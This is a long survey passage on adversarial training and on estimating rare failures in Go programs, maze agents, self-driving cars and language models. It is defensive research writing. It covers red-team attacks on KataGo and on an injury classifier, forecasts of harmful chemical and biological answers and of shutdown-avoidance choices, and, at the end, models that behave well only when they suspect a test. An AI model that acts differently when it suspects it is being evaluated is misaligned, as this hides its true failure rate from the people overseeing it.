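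Dennis and colleagues prove that an agent with the smallest possible worst-case regret succeeds in every level where success is possible. The result requires that some policy can do this, and that the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. An agent that fails in a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level always has regret smaller than the gap, because its regret is at most the difference between two successes or two failures. Minimising worst-case regret therefore rules out any agent that fails in a solvable level.

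Because R*(m) is unknown, the team's method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first and estimates regret as the second agent's best reward in a level minus the first agent's average. The designer and the second agent are trained to increase this difference, and the first agent is trained to reduce it. A maze with a walled-off goal scores zero because neither agent can reach the goal. But a solvable maze that neither agent can solve also scores zero, so the designer is not rewarded for building mazes whose solution the second agent has not found. The theorem applies only if training ends with the smallest possible worst-case regret, which is not guaranteed.

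The team tested its agents on hand-drawn mazes that none of them had trained on. PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials in one difficult maze and 18% in another. Agents trained by a designer that minimised their reward solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on randomly placed obstacles solved neither maze. These are large gains, but the PAIRED agents still failed most trials in both mazes, far short of the agent described in the theorem.

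### Editing levels instead of designing them

Training a network to design good levels turned out to be difficult, and a simpler method, prioritised level replay, often worked better. It draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and trains the agent on the ones with the highest regret. Its weakness is that random levels rarely contain complicated structures. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, dealt with this by editing levels, much as an evolutionary search over mazes does. Their method, ACCEL, works like this:

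1. Start with very simple levels, such as empty rooms, and store those with high estimated regret.
2. Train the agent on a stored level.
3. Make a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal.
4. Run the agent in the edited level without training on it, and store the level if its estimated regret is high.

The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If so, a few edits to one high-regret level can produce more of them, and the agent can train on variations instead of a single layout. Two mazes may look the same from the starting position but need different routes, so memorizing the route through the first will not help in the second.

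The team tested the agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, many times larger than the ones they had trained on. ACCEL agents solved 53% of them and prioritised level replay agents solved 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents had roughly learned to follow the wall on one side, a general strategy that applies to mazes they have never seen. But the test mazes all had connected walls, so the team could not tell from them whether the agents would fail in open rooms, as a simple wall-following program does.

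An experiment with a two-legged walker shows more directly how far such training generalizes. The level editor could change the height of stumps, the width of gaps and the roughness of the ground, but not add stairs.

| Obstacle | Could appear in training | Solved by ACCEL agents | Solved by prioritised level replay agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| Gaps | Yes | 61% | 20% |
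| Rough ground | Yes | 73% | 23% |
| Stairs | No | 12% | 2% |

Training on other obstacles helped somewhat with stairs, but much less than it did with obstacles in the editor's range. Stairs may also be harder for this robot, so lack of practice may not fully explain the low figure.

These experiments started with agents that failed constantly and trained them to solve more levels. None was designed to reduce a failure rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million. An agent that learns from its most common weaknesses will improve quickly at first, but its last few weaknesses may be much harder to find and fix.

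### Beating superhuman Go programs

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Gleave's team had used the same approach with the robots. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early under a particular set of scoring rules, and many Go players dismissed the result as a technicality. A later adversary exposed a real weakness in KataGo's play and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

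In the later attack, the adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses so many stones that it loses the game. The same attack worked on other leading Go programs without further training. It was also simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

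At DeepMind, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues worked on a similar method around the same time. They trained opponents to find the best reply to a fixed agent in several large games, including Go. This estimates the agent's exploitability, which is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. The estimate is a lower bound, because the agent might lose more to a better opponent.

Based on results like these, FAR.AI, a research organisation that Gleave co-founded, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance as AI systems become more capable. KataGo is a striking example because its average performance far exceeded that of human players.

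KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-picked positions from the attack to its training, which protected it against the original adversary. In 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. New adversaries trained against each defence beat all three. Most of the successful attacks again used rings of stones, even though two of the defences included training on many examples of them.

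The Go results are the clearest evidence that adversarial training can fix the specific examples an agent is trained on without fixing the broader class of failure. New versions of the same trick continued to work in Go, whereas in the robot game the next attack had to use a different method. Go should also be an easy setting for a defence, because the rules are exact, a computer can generate unlimited games, and nobody disputes who won. The attacks need no secret trigger, since a human can set them up on an ordinary board.

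A program that could reliably tell whether a ring was in danger would resist every version of the attack. The defended programs seem to have learned to recognise only particular kinds of ring position, which is enough to beat the adversary they trained against. Training does not require a program to learn a general rule for when a ring is in danger if recognising a few patterns is enough to avoid every loss.

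One response is to collect a wider variety of failures. In a December 2025 doctoral thesis, Mikayel Samvelyan used quality-diversity search, which divides situations into categories and keeps the worst failure found in each. For a football-playing agent, the categories included where on the pitch a situation started. This makes the search less likely to find one severe weakness and miss the others, but someone still has to choose the categories.

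### An attempt at very high reliability

In 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, tried to use adversarial training for its original purpose, making an unacceptable event extremely rare. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues wanted a language model that would continue stories without ever describing an injury. Ziegler explains in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that they left the story-writing model unchanged and trained a second network, a classifier, to reject its unacceptable continuations. Contractors then wrote passages to get injuries past the classifier, some with a tool that suggested changes, and the team trained the classifier on the passages that succeeded. After this training, contractors took 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it,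 up from 20.

The classifier had clearly improved, but these times suggest contractors were still finding failures at about half the earlier rate. Going from one failure in 1,000 to one in a million would take about ten halvings of the failure rate. Each new round would also cost more, because contractors would need twice as long to find the same number of failures. The time a person needs is only a rough measure of how many failures remain, since contractors may get better with practice or run out of ideas.

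Ziegler explains the project using a distinction he credits to Christiano. One difficulty in aligning AI is judging whether an action was good, and another is preventing even a single disastrous action. Redwood chose to focus on injuries because people can usually recognise them, which left mainly the second problem. That problem proved hard to solve even with human testers and a narrow task.

### When training removes a whole class

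*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise account of when this kind of training removes a class of failure. It studies a simulated mouse that should find a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always goes to that corner will do well in training but ignore cheese anywhere else. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still navigates competently but towards the wrong goal. It is a small version of what Christiano called a malign failure.

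Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes, and rewards run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α in average reward. Real training never reaches a perfect average, so suppose it stops within ε of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, as with α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, training could produce this mouse. If people then use it only in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it may fail almost every time.

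Now suppose training minimises the largest regret in any maze, again to within 0.01. If the mouse can see the whole maze, the best policy has no regret anywhere, so the trained mouse's regret is at most 0.01 in each maze. Its average regret is then at most 0.01 on any distribution of these mazes, including one where the cheese is never in the corner. A weaker guarantee holds for a mouse that sees only part of the maze.

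The guarantee covers a whole class of failures, including failures in mazes that never came up in training, but it rests on strong assumptions. The search must be able to produce every kind of maze the mouse might face, and training must come close to the minimum worst-case regret. The reward must also be correct in unusual mazes, which may be the ones the developer thought about least.

The experiments covered three tasks and varied α from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Agents trained on random mazes learned the wrong goal in two of the tasks until about 10% of the mazes distinguished the two goals, and in the third until about 1% did. Regret-based training needed far fewer of these mazes in most cases. The strongest version used ACCEL and calculated the best possible reward exactly. Its agents learned the right goal in all three tasks at every value of α above zero.

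Calculating the best possible reward is easy in a small maze but rarely possible in a realistic task. The team also tried estimating it as the highest reward the agent had earned in each level. In a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests, this version of ACCEL did worse than training on random levels. The training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was sensible. In the rare levels with ten keys and three chests, the mouse wasted time collecting keys it did not need. Since it seldom got a high reward there even by luck, the estimated regret was low, and ACCEL trained the agent too little on the levels that would have corrected the mistake.

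The search also has to be able to reach the unusual levels. In the main experiments, the team barred edits that could turn an ordinary level into one that separated the two goals. When the original training set contained no such levels (α = 0), ACCEL had none to work with and the mouse learned the wrong goal. When the team allowed edits that could move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could prevent the mistake even with the same training set.

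Adversarial training can therefore remove a class of failures if the search can produce every important variation and the agent can pass them all only by learning a general rule. Moving the cheese around a small maze meets both conditions. In Go, the search could produce any number of rings, but the defended programs passed in training without learning the general rule. In most of the other experiments, the evidence for a repair is weaker still, because the developers only showed that the agent did better on the failures they had collected or on a particular set of new tests. A fresh search against the retrained agent, with at least as many episodes as the first, is a much better check, though it can only find failures that the search can produce, and edits to a training level will never produce an input such as the factors of RSA-2048.

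## Measuring rare failures in road vehicles and language models since 2019

DeepMind's team could check its guided estimates by running a simulated car and humanoid millions of times. Nobody can do that with a real car on public roads, or with everything people might ask a chatbot. The car and the chatbot also face situations that no generator produced, so a tester has to work out what ordinary use looks like before estimating how often the system fails in it.

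### Dangerous traffic in a simulator

At about the same time as DeepMind, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) worked on the same estimation problem for driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* estimates the probability that a self-driving car gets into a dangerous encounter in ordinary highway traffic. To model this traffic, they trained neural networks to imitate the human drivers in videos of real highways, then fitted a probability distribution to the 404 numbers in the networks' last layer. Each simulated run drew new values for these numbers, which gave the five surrounding cars slightly different driving habits. It also drew new starting positions, angles and speeds.

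O'Kelly and colleagues guided their tests with the cross-entropy method, which DeepMind had rejected because a yes-or-no outcome gives it almost no information. They instead gave it a graded score, the shortest time to collision during each run. The method kept the riskiest 1% of each batch, shifted the traffic distribution towards those runs and repeated. It learned to box in the tested car and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%.

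The guided search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as random testing, a modest gain. For an event that occurs about once in 80,000 runs, 100,000 guided runs gave an estimate with a standard error of 45%, compared with about 70% for the same number of random runs. The search covered about 500 numbers at once, and the team had to limit how far it moved from normal traffic to keep the importance weights stable.

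The team measured distances from the centre of the car, so the graded score also gave a sideswipe a shorter time to collision than a crash at the front or rear, and the most dangerous runs included many sideswipes. A yes-or-no crash label would have avoided this, but the search could not then have learned from near misses.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied similar methods to OpenPilot, a driving system from Comma AI. They describe the work as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system.

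By then this was a research field of its own. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), led by Corso, divides it into three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. DeepMind had worked on the first and third. The second matters to engineers because a search can easily return a crash that happens only if several other drivers do something absurd at once, and preventing that crash would hardly make the car safer.

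### Training other drivers to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved the largest reductions in the amount of vehicle testing needed, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding traffic to drive adversarially toward the car under test, but only at carefully chosen moments.

In their simulator, every surrounding car chooses one of 33 actions each tenth of a second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. A model built from large records of real driving gives the natural probability of each action. A tester could make all the cars a little more aggressive all the time, but every change needs a correction, and hundreds of corrections multiplied together make the weights wildly uneven. Feng and colleagues therefore leave the traffic alone almost all the time:

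1. At each step, a formula based on the cars' positions and speeds estimates whether a crash could happen within about a second.
2. If not, every car follows its natural probabilities.
3. If so, the formula picks out the most threatening car and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network sets the probability that the car carries it out.
4. The simulator multiplies the run's weight by the natural probability of the chosen action, divided by the probability actually used.
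5. If the tested car crashes, the run's weight is added to the total. Dividing the total by the number of runs gives the crash rate.

Suppose a driver naturally cuts in at a given moment once in 10,000 times, and the network raises this to once in ten. A run with the cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and a run without it gets 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. The average weight is still 1. A crash that took two such cut-ins counts as a millionth of a crash. As with any importance sampling, the estimate is unbiased as long as every crash that could happen in natural traffic can also happen in the test.

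The network's training reward is 0 for a run without a crash. For a crash it is

r = −W × W_b,

where W is the weight the run would have under the network being trained, and W_b is its weight under the fixed rule that generated the training runs. It may seem odd to penalise crashes in a network that is supposed to cause them. But the average of W × W_b over crashes in the training runs equals the average of W² over crashes in the network's own runs, and that determines the variance of the estimate. The network can reduce the penalty only by making likely crashes happen more often, so that each one carries less weight.

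Almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to crashes, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on a related task because so few moments were useful. The team removed the uncritical moments from the training data, which on a two-lane highway made up more than 99.7% of all moments. The word "dense" in the paper's title refers to this step.

The fixed rule selects the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, which keeps it in the training data. When the network generated its own training runs, it underestimated the crash rate. A network that stops selecting a manoeuvre produces no data on the crashes that manoeuvre causes, and because crashes are penalised, training can even lead the network to avoid the manoeuvres it handles badly.

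The table shows how many tests were needed to narrow the 90% confidence interval to within 30% of the estimate on either side. Random testing needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

| Test | Random tests | Guided tests | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
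| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

In the tests in the last two rows, a real Lincoln drove around a track while a computer fed it data about virtual cars. The savings in those rows are not directly comparable with the others because Feng and colleagues used a simpler traffic model on the tracks, where even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group to drive.

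The team checked the highway estimate against 234 million runs in natural traffic, which would have included about 37 crashes at the measured rate of one in 6.3 million. The two estimates agreed, but 37 crashes determine the true rate only to within about 27%. A type of crash that made up a tenth of the total would have appeared about four times, so the guided tests could have missed it without the estimates clearly disagreeing.

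The formula for critical moments serves much the same purpose as DeepMind's failure predictor, but it is based on the physics of traffic and does not require a log of earlier failures. The paper does not cite Uesato and colleagues, and O'Kelly and colleagues did not use the predictor, so vehicle testing seems to have developed guided estimates largely independently of DeepMind's work. The trained traffic also tested a second driving system without retraining, about 1,000 times faster than random testing, so a developer may be able to reuse it when the car's software changes.

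The accuracy of all these crash rates depends on the traffic model. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong, their search can still find dangerous situations, but the estimated probability will be wrong. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the surrounding vehicles, and left weather and other conditions for later.

A company with cars already on the road can count crashes instead. Waymo supports its safety claims by comparing its injury crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers. This requires no model of other drivers. But at the human death rate, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would produce only about three deaths on average, so its record is much weaker evidence about fatal crashes than about injuries.

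### Outputs too rare to sample

For a language model, the test situation is a prompt, and nobody can write a formula for the distribution of prompts that people will type. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) by inventing eight simple distributions, such as random English words or pieces of computer code. Each token, a word or part of a word, was drawn independently.

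The failure was also artificial, since the model always output its most likely next token and the task was to estimate how often this would be one particular target token. The team ran three small models on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution to find the true probabilities, then selected targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to find most targets even once.

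Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first calculated which tokens at each position pushed the model towards the target output and sampled those tokens more often. It treated the positions separately, so it could miss the target output in a model that produces it only when the last two tokens match. The second took a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts that raised the target's score.

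The alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts instead of searching for a prompt that produces the target. It then estimates how often that activity would reach the region that produces the target. The better version splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records give 4.3 billion combinations.

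Suppose the target appears only when two independent events occur together, each with a probability of one in 10,000 prompts. The true probability is then one in 100 million, so a sample of about 65,000 prompts will almost certainly not contain both events in the same prompt. But each event will occur about 6.5 times on average. Pairing the parts across all prompts gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 contain both events, or one in 100 million. The method fails if the two parts are dependent at their extreme values, which can happen even when they are uncorrelated overall.

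Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in the experiments, and both beat random sampling. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens mattered more there. But Wu and Hilton think extrapolation deserves more work because it could succeed where no search can. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Nobody can find a prompt that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate that hash's probability by treating the outputs as random. Christiano, who advised the project, had used the factors of RSA-2048 to make a similar point about adversarial training.

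They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura-Saito loss, which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is 0, and the methods often returned 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester with a real model would not know these probabilities.

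Their own method breaks a rare event into stages. It might split a one-in-a-billion event into nine stages, with one in ten cases surviving each. At each stage, the method keeps the cases of internal activity that come closest to producing the target, makes new variations of them and raises the threshold for survival. It often gave the best estimates when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate.

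### Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a million

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used more realistic prompts and larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They briefly cite DeepMind's driving study as earlier work on rare behaviour but do not train a failure predictor. They start from the fact that a prompt that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another try. The chance of a harmful answer is the prompt's elicitation probability, the same quantity as f*(x) for the racing car.

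To find out how often a car crashes on one track, a tester has to run it many times. But a language model assigns a probability to every token, so a tester can calculate the exact probability of a particular harmful answer without ever seeing the model give it. This covers only one wording, though, and there may be thousands of ways to give the same harmful instructions.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that for large n,

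−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. This follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, if the extremes take one particular standard form. On suitable logarithmic scales it is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample and extend it.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. The power of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold:

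| One prompt in | Power of ten | Elicitation probability above | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 0.065 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures. But a set of 100,000 prompts is forecast to include one that produces a failure about once in 60 tries.

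The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the second exponent had been −4.5 instead of −4, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have fallen from 0.017 to 0.003, and if it had been −3.5, the forecast would have risen to 0.064. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line more stable, but the riskiest prompts in any sample still depend partly on chance.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts of the single riskiest prompt were within that range. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts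 had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. However, choosing an answer to a short question is very different from carrying out a plan.

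The largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tester had measured, because checking larger ones would have taken too much computation. They also relied on the assumption that prompts in use would come from the same distribution as those in the test. A trick that appears in one prompt in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of being in a sample of 1,000, and the other prompts may contain no sign of it.

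*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports a later, less favourable test of the same kind of forecast, using toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The forecast was too low for the riskiest prompt in all eleven language models tested. The paper proposes training models so that their risks are easier to forecast. During training, the method repeatedly splits the prompts into a small set and a large one, forecasts the highest risks in the large set from the small one, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. A model trained this way could still be dangerous, but the developer would have a better chance of knowing how dangerous before release.

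### Learning from a deliberately worse copy

DeepMind learned from earlier versions of an agent because they failed more often. With a language model, a tester can create a version that fails more often. Hongseok Namkoong, who worked with O'Kelly on the 2018 driving study, co-wrote a paper that uses this approach, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers keep the prompt fixed and change the weights of a copy of the model until it often produces the unwanted output. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

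The tester can calculate both probabilities exactly, so the estimate stays unbiased however much the copy differs from the original, provided the copy can still produce every failure the original can. But the weight is a product over every token, so small differences compound. Suppose the copy makes each token in one 200-token answer 5% more likely than the original does, and each token in another 5% less likely. The first answer gets a weight of about 1/17,000 and the second about 28,000. If both are failures, a single appearance of the second will dominate the estimate.

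Let μ be the true failure probability, r the copy's failure rate and N the number of samples. The variance of the estimate is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how differently the two models divide their failures among the possible answers. If the copy failed half the time and χ² were 0, 128 samples would give a standard error of only 9%, however rare the failure was. In practice, for events rarer than one in 10 million in GPT-2, 128 samples gave estimates of which 95% were typically within a factor of about 16. Most of the error must therefore come from χ², the part that depends on coverage.

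That is still a large improvement on random sampling, where 128 answers would almost certainly include no failures. For their simplest events, with probabilities from one in 10 million to one in a billion, Yang and colleagues report using on average more than 800 times less computation, even counting the training of the copy. They also warn that researchers cannot tell from the weights seen during training whether the copy has missed other routes to failure, a problem DeepMind's guided tests also had.

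A simpler way to make a worse copy is to leave the weights unchanged and push the model's internal activity in a harmful direction. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that pushing harder makes harmful answers more frequent but less like the original model's. Yang and colleagues estimate that this method is 10 to 20 times more efficient for harmful answers with a probability of around one in 10,000, and note that it needs examples of the failure to start with.

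Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model rather than from a worse copy. They stop partway through its answers and give more continuations to those that look likely to end in failure. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and the model's internal activity suggests that two of them are likely to fail. The tester makes 50 continuations from those two, with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 each, and 50 from the other 98, with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 each. If five of the risky continuations end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. An ordinary sample of 100 answers would have about an 18% chance of including a failure that rare.

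The estimate is unbiased even if the signs of trouble are useless, though the method then saves nothing. The method can only copy answers that have already appeared, so if none of the first 100 starts down the dangerous path, there is nothing to continue. A tester who later changes the definition of failure can reuse the same answers.

### Agents that take many steps

Small risks at each step add up over a long task. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a disastrous action at each step, a 1,000-step task will go wrong about once in 1,000 attempts. Yang and colleagues are concerned with such agents, including ones that might delete a company's database, but they tested their method on text from two models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. There is still no evidence that it works on a large model using tools for hours.

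Long tasks make every method in this family harder to use. To estimate how often robots fail, He and colleagues multiply the weights of individual steps. Their four-legged robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to produce 100 failures. Reweighting can reduce that number, but each additional step the tester alters adds another factor to the product. Feng and colleagues kept their products manageable by altering only a few moments, and a tester of software agents might do the same by intervening only when the agent is about to do something irreversible.

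Failures in long tasks also give the tester less to learn from. It is easy to define whether an agent has deleted important data, but agents almost never do it. Yang and colleagues suggest training the worse copy to take a step that must come before the failure, such as issuing a delete command. Many of its attempts will fail because the agent lacks permission, but that only wastes samples. Choosing a step that some kinds of failure don't involve would be much worse, because the copy might then hardly ever produce those failures.

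Splitting could also suit agents if the tester can save the state of a simulated computer halfway through a task and continue from it many times. This is easy when the agent works on an isolated set of files and much harder when it interacts with live websites or other people.

### Prompts from real users

A company with a chatbot already in use can take its test situations from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has a new model continue conversations from existing traffic and counts how often it misbehaves. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rates correlated with the real ones at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

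Much of that correlation came from categories in which GPT-5.4 behaved like GPT-5.2, so assuming no change would also have done well. The simulation beat that assumption in eight of the eleven categories where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. But because it draws conversations uniformly at random, a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations will almost never appear.

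Past traffic may also be a poor guide if the users change. *SCARCE* (2026) treats the users as a mixture in which an adjustable fraction η is hostile. The overall failure rate is then

F = (1 − η)f_b + ηf_h,

where f_b is the failure rate with ordinary users and f_h the rate with hostile ones. Suppose f_b is one in a billion and f_h is one in 1,000. If one user in 10,000 is hostile, the model fails about once in 10 million times. If one in 100 is hostile, it fails about once in 100,000 times, although the model is the same. Publishing the estimate for several values of η would be more informative than choosing one, since attackers can change their numbers and methods after release.

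For some narrow tasks, the tester can still write down the distribution of inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varies the details of test questions that models almost always answer correctly, identifies which details lead to mistakes, and reweights the results. This is close to DeepMind's original setting, except that the tests vary questions instead of race tracks.

Deciding whether a language model's answer counts as a failure is harder than detecting a fall. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each model 9,000 times on 90 prompts and applied several definitions of failure. Some counted only the clearest unsafe answers, while others also included gibberish or any answer that was not a refusal. How the models' failure rates compared depended on the definition. Labeling errors matter more as failures become rarer.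 If an automatic judge wrongly marks one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, and the model fails once in a million answers, about 99% of the reported failures will be false alarms.

### When the agent suspects a test

DeepMind's racing car could not detect whether it was being tested, so testing did not change its failure rate. Recent language models sometimes write that they may be in a test. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that evaluation becomes unreliable when a model can distinguish training from deployment and behaves well only in training.

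A model can suspect a test and behave normally anyway. If it does change its behaviour, the effect on the estimate can be large. Let s be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test and acts on the suspicion, t its failure rate in those tests and d its failure rate otherwise. The tester measures

st + (1 − s)d.

If a model never suspects a test in real use, its true failure rate is the rate at which it fails when it doesn't suspect one. If it suspected 90% of its tests and never failed in those, the measured rate would be one-tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Importance sampling would not correct it either, because it adjusts for how often the tester chose a situation and assumes that the agent would act the same way if the situation arose naturally.

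Guided testing could make this worse, because a search for dangerous situations tends to produce unusual ones, which a capable model may find more suspicious than ordinary requests. A failure predictor trained on the agent's history would also miss the problem if the agent had behaved well throughout training. Tests that continue real conversations are probably less suspicious, but the tester still has to simulate whatever tools and websites the agent would use next.

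Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution so broad that it gives some probability to every input the model could meet in use. A good estimator might then detect a model that misbehaves only after release, even if nobody could construct an input that causes the misbehavior. The definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict, so that the model could not meet it by accident on a meaningless input. No current method comes close to handling such a distribution.

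As a more immediate check, AISI proposes building agents that misbehave on purpose, such as one that starts misbehaving only after a set number of steps. The researchers would know when such an agent fails, so they could test whether an estimator comes near its true failure rate.
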